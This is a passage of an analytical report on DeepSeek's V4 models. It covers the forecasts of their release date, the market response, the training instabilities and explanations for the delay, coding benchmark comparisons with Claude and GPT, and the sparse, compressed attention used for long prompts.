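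An American official and the Financial Times' unnamed sources had given the same week for V4's release, but the model came out more than seven weeks after it. Both may have heard of the same plan, which could still change, so their agreement did not confirm the date. The newspaper's sources may not have known the project very well, since they also expected a model that could generate images and video, which V4 cannot do.

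After that date passed, the Chinese outlet Whale Lab moved its forecast to April, Dataconomy reported. On 3 April The Information wrote that DeepSeek would introduce V4 "likely in the next few weeks". A week later CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star DeepSeek targets late Apr for V4 model release* (2026) relayed a report by the Chinese outlet Chuangzhiji that Liang had told staff to expect the launch in late April. Then a former ByteDance researcher named Zhang published a post that many people took for a teaser. On 20 April CnTechPost's *DeepSeek V4 launch expected this week following researcher's tweet* (2026) predicted a release within days, and the release came that Friday.

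The Information reported in January that V4 would be released "in the coming weeks", and in April that it would be released in "the next few weeks". The release came fifteen weeks after the first report and three weeks after the second.

### What DeepSeek released on 24 April

DeepSeek released two models, V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. Both are mixture-of-experts models that can take in a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words (Gordon, 2026, *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*). The table compares their sizes, as given in DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek V4*, with those of V3.2.

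| | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters per token | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Active share | 5.5% | 4.6% | 3.1% |
| Experts the router selects | 8 of 256 | 6 of 256 | 6 of 384 |

V4-Pro has about 2.4 times as many parameters as V3.2 but uses only a third more for each token. It therefore needs far more memory, but its computation per token increases much less. V4-Flash has fewer parameters than V3.2 and uses fewer for each token. DeepSeek trained Flash on 32 trillion tokens and Pro on 33 trillion.

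Users can turn off the written-out reasoning in either model or choose between two levels of it. DeepSeek published the weights the same day under the MIT licence, as it had for R1. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* pointed out that other Chinese laboratories had recently been moving away from open releases.

DW explained that a preview lets a company use feedback from real users before it finalises a model. But anyone could download this one, use it in DeepSeek's app or pay for access through the API, which lets other programs use the model. It seems fair to treat 24 April as V4's release and to say that the February forecast was about ten weeks too early. It was almost six months too early for the official version of Pro.

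DeepSeek ended its announcement by asking people to rely only on its official accounts for news about the company.

### The market response

Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent after R1's release. On the day of the V4 preview, they rose 4.3 percent to a record close, taking the company's value back above $5 trillion. Financial News' *Nvidia Hits Record High Again, Reclaims $5 Trillion Market Cap* (2026) attributed the rise to surprisingly good earnings at Intel. The rise shows that V4 caused no panic, but not that investors liked the model.

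Share prices moved more in China. Gordon reported that shares in SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's AI chips, rose 10 percent in Hong Kong, while MiniMax and Zhipu (listed there as Knowledge Atlas) each lost more than 9 percent. Investors apparently saw V4 as a bigger threat to DeepSeek's Chinese rivals than to Nvidia, and as good news for China's chip industry.

The sell-off over R1 had come a week after its launch, so one trading day was a limited test of the market's reaction to V4. But on the following Monday the South Korean and Taiwanese stock markets reached new highs, and a Reuters story in BusinessWorld called the response to V4 "subdued". Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Reuters that share prices already reflected the expectation of new competitors. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of Ankura China Advisors thought the "wow factor" belonged to the previous year, and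 that the important question now was whether China could keep advancing with its own chips.

V4 also stood out less from its competitors than R1 had. R1 had seemed to leap past every other Chinese model, whereas Artificial Analysis placed V4 Pro among the leading open-weight models but not clearly ahead of them. Releases by Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba that winter had made a lead like R1's much harder to achieve. It would have been a little easier in mid-February, when GLM-5 and Qwen 3.5 had been out for a few days at most.

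### The official versions

On 29 June, DeepSeek announced that it would release the official V4 in mid-July. This was the first release date to come from the company rather than from leaks and guesses. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek to launch V4 in mid-July with new peak-time API pricing* (2026), the company promised improvements in mathematics, coding and agent tasks.

DeepSeek missed that date too. Caixin's *DeepSeek Releases Official V4-Flash Model as China’s AI Race Intensifies* (2026) reported that the official V4-Flash came out on Friday 31 July, without Pro. TechNode's *DeepSeek puts V4-Flash API into public beta* (2026) noted that the update applied only to the API, not to the models in DeepSeek's app or on its website. DeepSeek also published the weights that day. Willison (2026), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, gave the model's size as 304 billion parameters, although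 DeepSeek said it was unchanged from the preview's 284 billion. The two figures probably count different parts of the files.

V4-Pro followed two weeks later. By 12 August it was available through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models, but Willison (2026), writing that day in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, found no obvious announcement from DeepSeek. DeepSeek (2026) announced the model the next day and also put it on its app and website. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) gives the same date for the release of the weights, again under the MIT licence. By 10 September DeepSeek had moved on to V4.1-Flash.

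The official Flash kept the preview's architecture. Its gains came from post-training, the more specialized training that follows training on general text. It improved enough to beat the April preview of Pro in several independent tests, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek Releases Official V4 Pro Model as it Steps Up Expansion* (2026). This was surprising because Flash has about a sixth as many parameters as Pro.

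It suggests that DeepSeek released the preview with a lot of useful training still to do. The company could have waited until August for a better model, or perhaps released a rougher one before April. The launch date depended partly on how finished Liang and his team wanted V4 to be, which an insider in January could hardly have known.

### Explanations for the delay

DeepSeek had never publicly promised to release V4 in February, so it had no missed deadline to explain. Others have suggested trouble in training, the move to Huawei's chips and disagreements inside the company as reasons the model did not come out that month.

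In its technical report, DeepSeek described "notable instability challenges" during training in the form of loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's prediction errors. Returning to a saved copy of the model helped only until the spikes came back.

The team traced the problem to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, which the router seemed to make worse. Normally the router and the rest of the network change together at every training step, so a disturbance in one immediately affects the other. The team broke this loop by using slightly older parameters for the routing. If the gap were ten steps, for example, the experts at step 1,000 would use the current parameters, but each token would go to the experts that the model would have selected at step 990. A disturbance at step 999 couldn't affect the selection until step 1,009, which would leave time for it to die down.

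DeepSeek calls this Anticipatory Routing because the software computes the selections in advance and stores them. Training takes about 20 percent longer while it is on, so the team used it only after a spike. They made a short rollback to an earlier copy of the model, turned on Anticipatory Routing, and later returned to normal training.

The second remedy, clamping, limits the extreme values directly. Each expert multiplies pairs of numbers, and DeepSeek kept one number in each pair between −10 and 10 and the other at or below 10. If both numbers were 300, their product would be 90,000 without the limits and about 100 with them. The team said it did not fully understand why either remedy works.

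The remedies can't have added much time to the training. If Anticipatory Routing was on for a tenth of the training, it made the run 2 percent longer, or two days in a run of 100. Finding the remedies could have taken much longer, since the engineers first had to see the simpler fix fail and then test alternatives. But the team gave no dates for any of this and did not connect it with a late release. The South China Morning Post's report could also be true without any instability, because a bigger model takes longer to train even when nothing goes wrong.

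The January report claimed that V4 learned throughout training "without degradation". Given the spikes, this was wrong if it meant that training was smooth. It may be right if it meant only that the model lost no ability in the end, since the team wrote that neither remedy harmed performance.

The Huawei explanation has more sources, though they differ on what the work involved. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* (2026) relayed a post by Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster. According to the post, DeepSeek had spent months reworking its software to perform well on Huawei's Ascend chips. This may be true, but the account had an obvious reason to favor an explanation that presents the delay as a contribution to national self-reliance.

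The technology outlet 36Kr, in a less flattering account translated in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, blamed the delay on moving the training software from Nvidia to Huawei chips and on changes in how DeepSeek made decisions. It also reported a "relatively serious" training failure in mid-2025. An insider recalled that staff disagreed about the direction of training and that Liang made demands that were hard to compromise on. ChinaTalk also mentioned that The Paper, a Shanghai news site, had listed important researchers who left for Tencent, ByteDance and other companies. Their departures may have contributed to the delay.

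Reporting from before the launch supports part of this. In late February, Reuters' *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say* reported that DeepSeek had given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a head start of several weeks to prepare their software for the new model, while Nvidia and AMD got no access. An analyst quoted in AFP's *Waiting for DeepSeek* thought such a move would need "substantial re-engineering" and could slow development.

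It is less clear that DeepSeek did much of V4's training on Huawei chips. The American official whom Reuters quoted in February said DeepSeek had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and ChinaTalk also concluded that the training had relied on Nvidia. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* pointed out that "training" covers several stages, and that Huawei had not specified which stages used its hardware. If the long first stage ran on Nvidia chips, much of the Huawei work was probably for running the finished model. DeepSeek could have launched on Nvidia chips and added Huawei support later, unless it had too few Nvidia chips to serve its users. It may have had too few, since it warned in April that a shortage of computing power was limiting Pro's service.

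These explanations also cover different delays. The failure in mid-2025 may be why DeepSeek didn't release V4 that year, but it can't explain why a plan that two people described in January 2026 had failed by February. The best evidence for that is the South China Morning Post's report, which appeared before the date had passed, gave a specific reason, and correctly predicted that only a small update would come. The later weeks are harder to explain. By 23 February the American official was describing the model as already trained, so the remaining time may have gone into post-training, preparing it for Huawei's chips, or both.

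### R2 and the record of dated reports

The reports about R2 in 2025 had been even less accurate. That February, three people familiar with DeepSeek told Reuters that it was speeding up work on the successor to R1. Two of them said the company had planned to release R2 in early May and now wanted it out as early as possible, according to Dawn's *DeepSeek rushes to launch new AI model as China goes all in* (2025). In late May DeepSeek released an update to R1 instead. In late June The Information still described R2 as forthcoming, and reported that a shortage of Nvidia chips in China might limit its use there.

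In August the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed the model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. Huawei had sent engineers to DeepSeek's office to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run. A copy of the Financial Times article, *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei’s chips*, adds that labelling the training data took longer than expected.

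DeepSeek never released R2, and may no longer have needed a separate reasoning model after V3.1. The failed run that the Financial Times reported also resembles a failure that 36Kr dated to mid-2025 and described as part of V4's history. If they were the same event, the reporters were describing a real project under a name that DeepSeek later dropped.

The table lists the main dated forecasts for R2 and V4.

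| Forecast made | Source | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Reuters, in Dawn | R2 by early May 2025 | Never released |
| 9 January 2026 | The Information | V4 in mid-February | About ten weeks early |
| About 2 February | South China Morning Post, in Newsquawk | Only a minor upgrade before the New Year | Correct |
| 23 February | US official, in Reuters | V4 "as soon as" the next week | More than seven weeks early |
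| 28 February | Financial Times, in Taibo | V4 the next week | More than seven weeks early |
| After the March date passed | Whale Lab, in Dataconomy | V4 in April | Correct |
| 3 April | The Information | V4 "likely in the next few weeks" | Correct |
| 10 April | Chuangzhiji, in CnTechPost | V4 in late April | Correct |
| 20 April | CnTechPost | V4 that week | Correct |
| 29 June | DeepSeek, in TechNode | Official V4 in mid-July | Flash about two weeks late, Pro about four |

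Five of the ten forecasts were right, but that count overstates how reliable they were. Four of the five concerned the same April launch, and some of the outlets that published them may have been repeating one another. The fifth predicted that V4 would not appear. The five wrong forecasts were all too early, as one would expect when sources describe plans and the work then takes longer.

Two predictions made shortly before the expected release dates were still wrong. The Financial Times incorrectly predicted a release the following week, and DeepSeek itself was wrong about a release date two weeks away, even though a preview of the model was already in use.

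## The claim that V4 beat Claude and GPT at coding

The best-known claim in the January report was that V4 had beaten Claude and GPT in DeepSeek's internal coding tests. Anthropic's strongest model at the time was Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's was GPT-5.2, both less than two months old. By late April, when the V4 preview came out, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released at least two newer models. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek V4*, compares V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but Opus 4.7 had come out a week before V4 and GPT-5.5 only hours before.

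Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), a newsletter article from launch day, criticised DeepSeek for leaving out Opus 4.7. DeepSeek could have quoted the scores Anthropic had already published, even if a week left little time to rerun a large set of tests. Handy AI did so, and the last two columns below show its figures for the two newest models. The scores for the January rivals are those Alibaba and Moonshot published that month, with Alibaba's first where they differ. The V4-Pro scores are for the April preview at its highest reasoning setting, and dashes mark missing scores.

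| Test | V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (%) | 93.5 | 84.8 / 82.2 | 87.7 | 88.8 | – | – | – |
| Codeforces (rating) | 3206 | – | – | – | 3168 | – | – |
| SWE-bench Verified (%) | 80.6 | 80.9 | 80.0 | 80.8 | – | 87.6 | – |
| SWE-bench Pro (%) | 55.4 | – | – | 57.3 | 57.7 | 64.3 | 58.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (%) | 67.9 | 59.3 | – | 65.4 | 75.1 | 69.4 | 82.7 |

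### Contest problems

V4-Pro did best on contest problems. It scored 93.5 percent on LiveCodeBench, almost five points above Opus 4.6 and about two above Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek had no score for GPT-5.4. Its lead over the January rivals was larger. GPT-5.2 failed about 12 percent of the problems, roughly twice as many as V4-Pro.

V4 never entered a Codeforces contest, so DeepSeek estimated its rating from 14 past contests in the site's top division, held between May and November 2025, with 114 problems in all. The model wrote 32 programs for each problem. DeepSeek drew 10 of them at random, put them in random order, treated them as a contestant's successive attempts and judged them on test cases written by experts. If the first correct program came third, the model received the median score of the people who had solved that problem after two failed attempts. The model's total score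 in each contest determined its rank among the human contestants, and DeepSeek calculated a rating from that rank. It averaged the rating over all possible draws and then over the 14 contests.

This method favors a model that is right only some of the time. If 8 of the 32 programs for a problem are correct, a draw of 10 will include at least one of them about 97 percent of the time, so the model will nearly always get some points for a problem that it fails on three out of four attempts. The model also has no time pressure, since it receives a typical human's score however long it takes.

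V4's Codeforces rating is 38 points higher than GPT-5.4's 3168, a lead that in this kind of rating system means finishing ahead about 55 percent of the time. DeepSeek published no margin of error, and with only 14 contests the order of the two models could easily change. No Claude model has a Codeforces score. The result does support DeepSeek's statement that an open model had for the first time matched a closed one in programming contests. V4-Pro would have ranked 23rd among the site's human contestants.

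The lead depends on letting the model write out its reasoning. With reasoning turned off, V4-Pro's score on LiveCodeBench drops from 93.5 to 56.8 percent, far below every rival's score in the table. On SWE-bench Verified, it drops only from 80.6 to 73.6 percent. A model repairing a repository can run the code and read the error messages, which may make up for some of the missing reasoning.

The smaller V4-Flash did almost as well on these puzzles. At its highest setting it scored 91.6 percent on LiveCodeBench, ahead of Opus 4.6, and its Codeforces rating of 3052 matched Gemini 3.1 Pro's. But on Terminal-Bench 2.0 it scored 11 points lower than V4-Pro. If DeepSeek's employees tested something like Flash in January, they could have seen it beat Claude at contest problems but would probably have been disappointed with it on other coding tasks.

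### Repairs to software and work at the command line

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so each task is worth 0.2 points. V4-Pro therefore solved one task fewer than Opus 4.6, one or two fewer than Opus 4.5, and three more than GPT-5.2. These differences are far too small to rank the models, because a score of about 80 percent on 500 tasks has a sampling error of roughly 3.5 points in either direction. The seven-point gap between V4-Pro and Opus 4.7 equals 35 tasks, which chance alone is unlikely to explain.

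On SWE-bench Pro, which uses longer and harder repairs, V4-Pro scored about two points below both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and nine below Opus 4.7. It also scored below two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 (58.6 percent) and GLM-5.1 (58.4 percent), the successors to the winter's K2.5 and GLM-5.

The results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 are more mixed. V4-Pro beat Opus 4.6 by two and a half points and was only a point and a half behind Opus 4.7. It was almost nine points ahead of the 59.3 percent that Moonshot had published for Opus 4.5 in January. But it was seven points behind GPT-5.4 and almost fifteen behind GPT-5.5. Judging by this test alone, V4 seemed about as good as Claude in April and clearly worse than GPT.

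These comparisons are rough, because a score depends partly on the software around the model. DeepSeek tested V4 with its own program, which gives the model a command line and a file-editing tool and lets it take up to 500 steps. The other companies have their own programs and have had time to learn what suits their models. DeepSeek's report also mentions known faults in Terminal-Bench 2.0. On a corrected subset of the tasks, V4-Pro scored about 72 percent instead of 67.9.

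DeepSeek's own scores only partly support the claim in its launch announcement that V4-Pro was the best open model on agentic coding benchmarks. V4-Pro led the other open models by 0.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 1.2 points on Terminal-Bench, but Kimi K2.6 beat it on SWE-bench Pro and the multilingual version of SWE-bench. DeepSeek claimed less in its technical report, where it describes V4-Pro as comparable to K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in this kind of work and says all three still lag behind the closed models. On launch day, Hugging Face, which hosts the weights, called the scores "competitive, but not SOTA", meaning not the best available.

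### DeepSeek's own test of 30 tasks

The January report was about DeepSeek's internal benchmarks, and the technical report contains one. More than 50 of the company's engineers contributed about 200 difficult tasks from their own work. The tasks included adding features, fixing bugs, reorganising code and diagnosing faults, in languages and tools such as Rust, C++ and CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. Each task came with its original repository and a human-written marking scheme. DeepSeek kept 30 tasks after checking them for quality.

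*DeepSeek V4* gives the results as percentages. All of them correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 30.

| Model | Pass rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 14 |
| V4-Pro, highest reasoning setting | 67% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 73% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 80% | 24 |

V4-Pro was one task behind Opus 4.5, and two behind when Opus, like V4, was allowed to reason. DeepSeek said that V4 "significantly outperforms" Sonnet 4.5 and approaches Opus 4.5. It did not discuss Opus 4.6's score of 80 percent in the text, and Hugging Face repeated only the scores for V4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

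Thirty tasks are too few to measure V4's success rate precisely. If its true rate on this kind of work were two in three, its score on a new set of 30 tasks would typically be off by 8 or 9 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval around its result runs from about 49 to 81 percent, which includes the scores of both versions of Opus 4.5 and, barely, that of Opus 4.6.

Every model attempted the same tasks, so the comparison depends on the tasks where two models had different results. DeepSeek did not publish these, but if V4 and Opus 4.5 differed on nine tasks, for example, Opus would have solved five of them and V4 four, which is as close to a tie as nine tasks allow. Opus 4.6's four-task lead over V4 is not conclusive either. Even if Opus 4.6 solved everything V4 did and four more, two equally good models would produce a split that lopsided one time in eight. V4's six-task lead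 over Sonnet 4.5 is harder to attribute to chance. If Sonnet solved nothing that V4 failed, equally good models would differ this much only about 3 percent of the time, but if the two differed on ten tasks and V4 solved eight of them, the figure would be 11 percent.

The choice of tasks may also have affected the result. DeepSeek dropped about 85 percent of the original 200 tasks and didn't explain what "quality" meant. Removing tasks with broken software or a vague marking scheme would be harmless, but removing tasks that V4's developers found unreasonable might not be. Only DeepSeek could have trained on its own private code, which should, if anything, have helped V4. Its loss to Opus 4.5 on this test is therefore fairly strong evidence that V4 was not clearly better.

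The table includes no GPT model, so the only internal coding test that DeepSeek published for V4 cannot show whether V4 beat GPT, as the January report claimed.

DeepSeek also surveyed 85 of its developers and researchers who had used V4-Pro for coding in their daily work. It asked whether the model was ready to be their main coding model, compared with other leading models. Fifty-two percent said yes, 39 percent leaned towards yes and fewer than 9 percent said no. Respondents complained that the model made trivial mistakes, misread vague instructions and sometimes thought for too long.

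These people know the model well, but they also work for the company that made it. Being ready to serve as a main coding model is also a lower standard than being better than Claude, since a slightly worse model may still be good enough for nearly everything and cost much less. Handy AI quotes DeepSeek as saying that its engineers found V4 better than Sonnet 4.5, close to Opus 4.6 without reasoning, and still behind Opus 4.6 with reasoning. That is surprisingly frank for a launch announcement, and it agrees with the 30-task test.

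### What outside testers found in the preview

The most detailed independent evaluation came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, a body of the United States government that tests AI models. CAISI (2026) ran V4-Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and published the results a week after the launch. Two of the benchmarks concern software engineering:

| Test (%) | V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
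|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |

CAISI ran all the models with the same program and the same token allowance. Opus 4.6 scored about two points lower on SWE-bench Verified than in DeepSeek's table, and V4 scored almost seven points lower. The two had tied in DeepSeek's report, but V4 finished five points behind in CAISI's test. DeepSeek's program may suit V4 especially well. The token allowance may also have hurt V4, because it tends to write a great deal, and a model that runs out of tokens before finishing a repair fails the task. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) found V4 to be one of the wordiest models the firm had tested, with 190 million tokens of output over the full set of tests.

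PortBench, CAISI's own test, requires the model to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. CAISI has not published the tasks, so nobody could have trained on them. V4 scored 16 points below Opus 4.6 and 34 below GPT-5.5. Its larger deficit on this private test may mean that DeepSeek had concentrated on the kinds of task found in public benchmarks. But rewriting a program is also different from repairing one, and V4 may be worse at it.

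CAISI combined the nine benchmarks into a single scale with a method from educational testing. The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the difference between the two. An extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1260. On a task that V4-Pro has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent. But software engineering makes up only a fifth of the score, and the rest comes from mathematics, science, abstract puzzles and computer security.

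CAISI concluded that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI took some reasonable precautions against the bias toward American models that might be expected from an American agency. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's score on a science test to make sure it was running the model properly.

DeepSeek itself estimated a lag of three to six months on reasoning benchmarks, where it put V4-Pro ahead of GPT-5.2 and slightly behind GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some coverage, including the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, presents this as an admission about V4 in general, but DeepSeek gave no estimate in months for coding. If V4 was about level with Opus 4.5 in the 30-task test, it was five months behind Anthropic at launch, which falls within the same range.

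Both estimates are typical of the last few years. According to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. CAISI's verdict also looks less damaging to the January claim on this index, which gives GPT-5 a score of 150.0 and Opus 4.5 a score of 149.9. A model as capable as GPT-5 would therefore be about as capable as Opus 4.5, the best Claude available in January, even though GPT-5 is three months older. It would be somewhat weaker than GPT-5.2, which scores 152.0, although Epoch's margins of error for GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 overlap.

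Artificial Analysis gave the preview of V4-Pro 52 points on its general index, ten more than V3.2 and two fewer than Kimi K2.6. In February, GPT-5.2 had 51 points and Opus 4.6 had 53. This index isn't specific to coding either, but like most of the other evidence, it places V4 near the leading models of the previous winter.

### The August version

The official V4-Pro of 13 August was a much better model than the preview, though it is hard to say how much better at coding. As far as Willison (2026) could tell, DeepSeek posted its first benchmark results for the model in its official group on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service. Somebody copied them to Reddit, where moderators deleted the post as "low-effort", and they then reappeared as a plain-text table on the forum Hacker News.

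NVIDIA later listed a score of 87.9 percent for V4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revised version of the command-line test. Vals AI ran the full test three times and got 54.7 percent, which placed V4 33rd of the 52 models it had tested. The 33-point gap is far too big to be sampling error. Differences in the program surrounding the model must account for some of it. Slow responses may account for more, since Terminal-Bench tasks have time limits and Vals AI recorded an average of 58 minutes per test on its main index.

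By contrast, V4 scored 96.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified when Vals AI tested it. Among the 82 models listed, it ranked second to Claude Opus 5, which scored 97.0 percent, and ahead of every GPT model and every other Claude model.

There are reasons to be careful with this score. The tasks and their solutions are public, and Raschka had already suspected in February that the test could no longer distinguish between the best models. Vals AI also reported a strangely low cost of two cents per task, compared with $1.29 for Opus 5. At DeepSeek's price of $3.96 per million output tokens, two cents pays for about 5,000 tokens, even if reading the code costs nothing. That is very little for a model on its highest reasoning setting to find a fault in an unfamiliar repository. One possible explanation is that V4 had seen many of the repairs, or very similar ones, during training. Vals AI doesn't accuse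 it of this, and the cost figure could be wrong. But V4 scored only 55 percent on Terminal-Bench, and a model that can repair 96 percent of these repositories should probably do better.

Results from broader tests are more believable. On the Vals Index, which covers several kinds of professional work, V4-Pro rose from 42.9 percent for the preview to 52.4 percent for the official version, which ranked 18th. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models, measured a gain of 10.6 points on its own index of work tasks. V4 scored 59.7 on that index, slightly above its Chinese rivals Qwen 3.8 Max and Kimi K3 and about seven points below the leaders, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

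Newer models soon overtook V4-Pro. By November it was 27th of 36 on the Vals Index, with almost the same score as in August. It would be wrong to describe V4 in late 2026 as one of the best coding models in the world overall, although V4-Pro was still second on SWE-bench Verified.

### How the January claim could have been true

The broad claim in the retellings that V4 would beat Claude and GPT at coding on release was mostly wrong. The preview won on contest problems, tied with Opus 4.6 on one set of code-repair tasks and lost to both companies' models on the harder set. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were further ahead, and CAISI found a larger gap when it tested the models under equal conditions.

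The released model's scores suggest several ways in which The Information's narrower claim, about initial tests inside DeepSeek, could have been accurate.

The simplest explanation is that the tests resembled programming contests. V4-Pro's lead over Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on LiveCodeBench is large enough that an earlier, weaker version could also have beaten both. DeepSeek has its own Codeforces benchmark, built from contests that had finished by November, so it could have run this kind of test before January.

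The employees may instead have compared V4 with Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper Claude model that was current in January. V4 beat it by 20 points on the company's 30 tasks. This explanation is rather plausible because DeepSeek still used Sonnet 4.5 as a reference point in April, when it described its engineers' experience. If so, the claim that V4 beat Claude was true of Sonnet 4.5 but not of the best Claude model.

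Or V4 may have beaten Opus 4.5 itself by luck. An employee who saw it win by one task in January could have truthfully told someone that it won, but a one-task margin is almost no evidence that V4 was better at coding.

It is also unclear what "V4" was in January. After the long first stage of training, DeepSeek trained separate specialists for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, using worked examples and then the method of scored attempts that it had used for R1. It then trained a single model to imitate them all. As this model writes an answer, the training moves the probability it gives each token towards the probability that the relevant specialist would give. A specialist can be better in its own field than the combined model, which has to be good at everything. If DeepSeek was still at the specialist stage in January, the employees may have tested a coding specialist that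 the company never released.

This later training mattered a great deal for coding. Before it, V4-Pro was not consistently better than V3.2. *DeepSeek V4* reports that it scored 76.8 percent on HumanEval, a test of short functions, against 62.8 for the older model, but only 59.2 against 63.9 on BigCodeBench, where programs have to use many existing code libraries. Whether V4 could beat Claude in January would have depended heavily on how much of the later training DeepSeek had finished by then.

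The published evidence makes it easy to believe that V4 led Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 at contest problems in January, and that it led Sonnet 4.5 at practical work. A clear lead over Opus 4.5 at practical work is doubtful, because the April model lost to it on DeepSeek's own tasks after three more months of development. There is less evidence for comparing V4 with GPT-5.2 at practical work. V4-Pro beat GPT-5.2 at contest problems and matched it on SWE-bench Verified, but DeepSeek has published no internal test of practical coding that includes any GPT model.

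## The claim about very long coding prompts

CGTN's *DeepSeek to launch coding-focused AI model, the Information reports* (2026) relayed another claim from the January report, that V4 had made "breakthroughs in handling and processing extremely long coding prompts". DeepSeek had trained its previous model, V3.2, on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. V4 accepts up to a million tokens, or about 100,000 lines of code, but how well it uses such long prompts is harder to say. It can handle them because it processes most of a long text only in condensed form, so it may lose details such as an exact variable name from a distant file.

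### Why long prompts are expensive

Ordinary attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so processing a million-token prompt takes about half a trillion comparisons in each layer. If the model then writes a 2,000-token repair, that takes another two billion, a million for each new token. A company with many users also has to keep a separate KV cache for each conversation. *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (Li, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) describes this memory as the bottleneck in running models on long texts.

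Coding agents run into this problem quickly. Hugging Face's article *DeepSeek V4* explains that an agent adds the result of every tool call to its context, so every later token takes more computation. An agent that has opened 40 files of 5,000 tokens each already has 200,000 tokens in its context, even if the user's request was one sentence long.

Li and colleagues also note that models often struggle to use information spread across a long context, and Hugging Face's article calls a million-token limit "just capacity, not performance".

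### V3.2's sparse attention

DeepSeek had already reduced the cost of long prompts in V3.2. Before a layer applies its full attention, a small extra network called the lightning indexer scores every earlier token for its relevance to the current one. The layer then applies full attention to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and ignores the rest. DeepSeek calculates the score like this:

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} w_{t,h}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(q_{t,h} \cdot k_s)$$

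Here *t* is the current token, *s* is an earlier token, and *I* is the score of *s* for *t*. The indexer has *H* heads, which are parallel searches that can each look for something different. The model computes a query *q* from the current token for each head *h*, and a single key *k* from the earlier token for all heads. Both are lists of numbers. The dot means multiplying them number by number and adding the results, so a large value indicates a good match. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The weight *w*, also computed from the current token, determines how much each head counts.

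Suppose there are two heads with weights of 0.5 and 1, and the model is about to write the arguments of a function call. A token in an unrelated comment has match values of 3 and −2. The negative value counts as 0, so the token scores 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 1.5. A token in the function's definition has match values of 1 and 2, so it scores 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2.5. If only one of them fits among the 2,048, the layer reads the token from the definition.

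To teach the indexer which tokens matter, DeepSeek froze an earlier model with ordinary attention and trained only the indexer for 1,000 steps to predict how that model's attention distributed its weight over the text. The team then switched on the selection and trained the whole model, so that the rest of the network could adapt to reading only 2,048 tokens at a time.

Ignoring the other tokens seems to have done little harm. DeepSeek cites an Artificial Analysis test of reasoning over long texts, in which V3.2-Exp scored four points higher than V3.1-Terminus, which applied full attention to every token. At the end of a 128,000-token text, V3.2-Exp applied full attention to less than a sixtieth as many tokens.

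But the indexer still has to score all 128,000 tokens. *IndexCache* (2026), a paper on making V3.2's method faster, describes the indexer's computation as about a tenth of the main attention's. Every layer repeats the search from scratch, though, so with very long texts it becomes a significant part of the total computation. *ADIndex* (2026) adds that the work of searching a whole prompt grows with the square of its length. A prompt of a million tokens therefore needs about 60 times as much searching as one of 128,000.

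### How V4 condenses the text

V4 keeps the indexer, but it has fewer entries to search. DeepSeek's models since V2 had compressed each token's cache entry but still stored one entry per token. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (Liu and Li, 2026) describes how V4 also compresses along the length of the text, so that several tokens share an entry.

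About half of V4's layers use Compressed Sparse Attention, or CSA, which merges every four tokens into one entry of 512 numbers. In its technical report, *DeepSeek V4*, the company defines the merged entry as a weighted sum:

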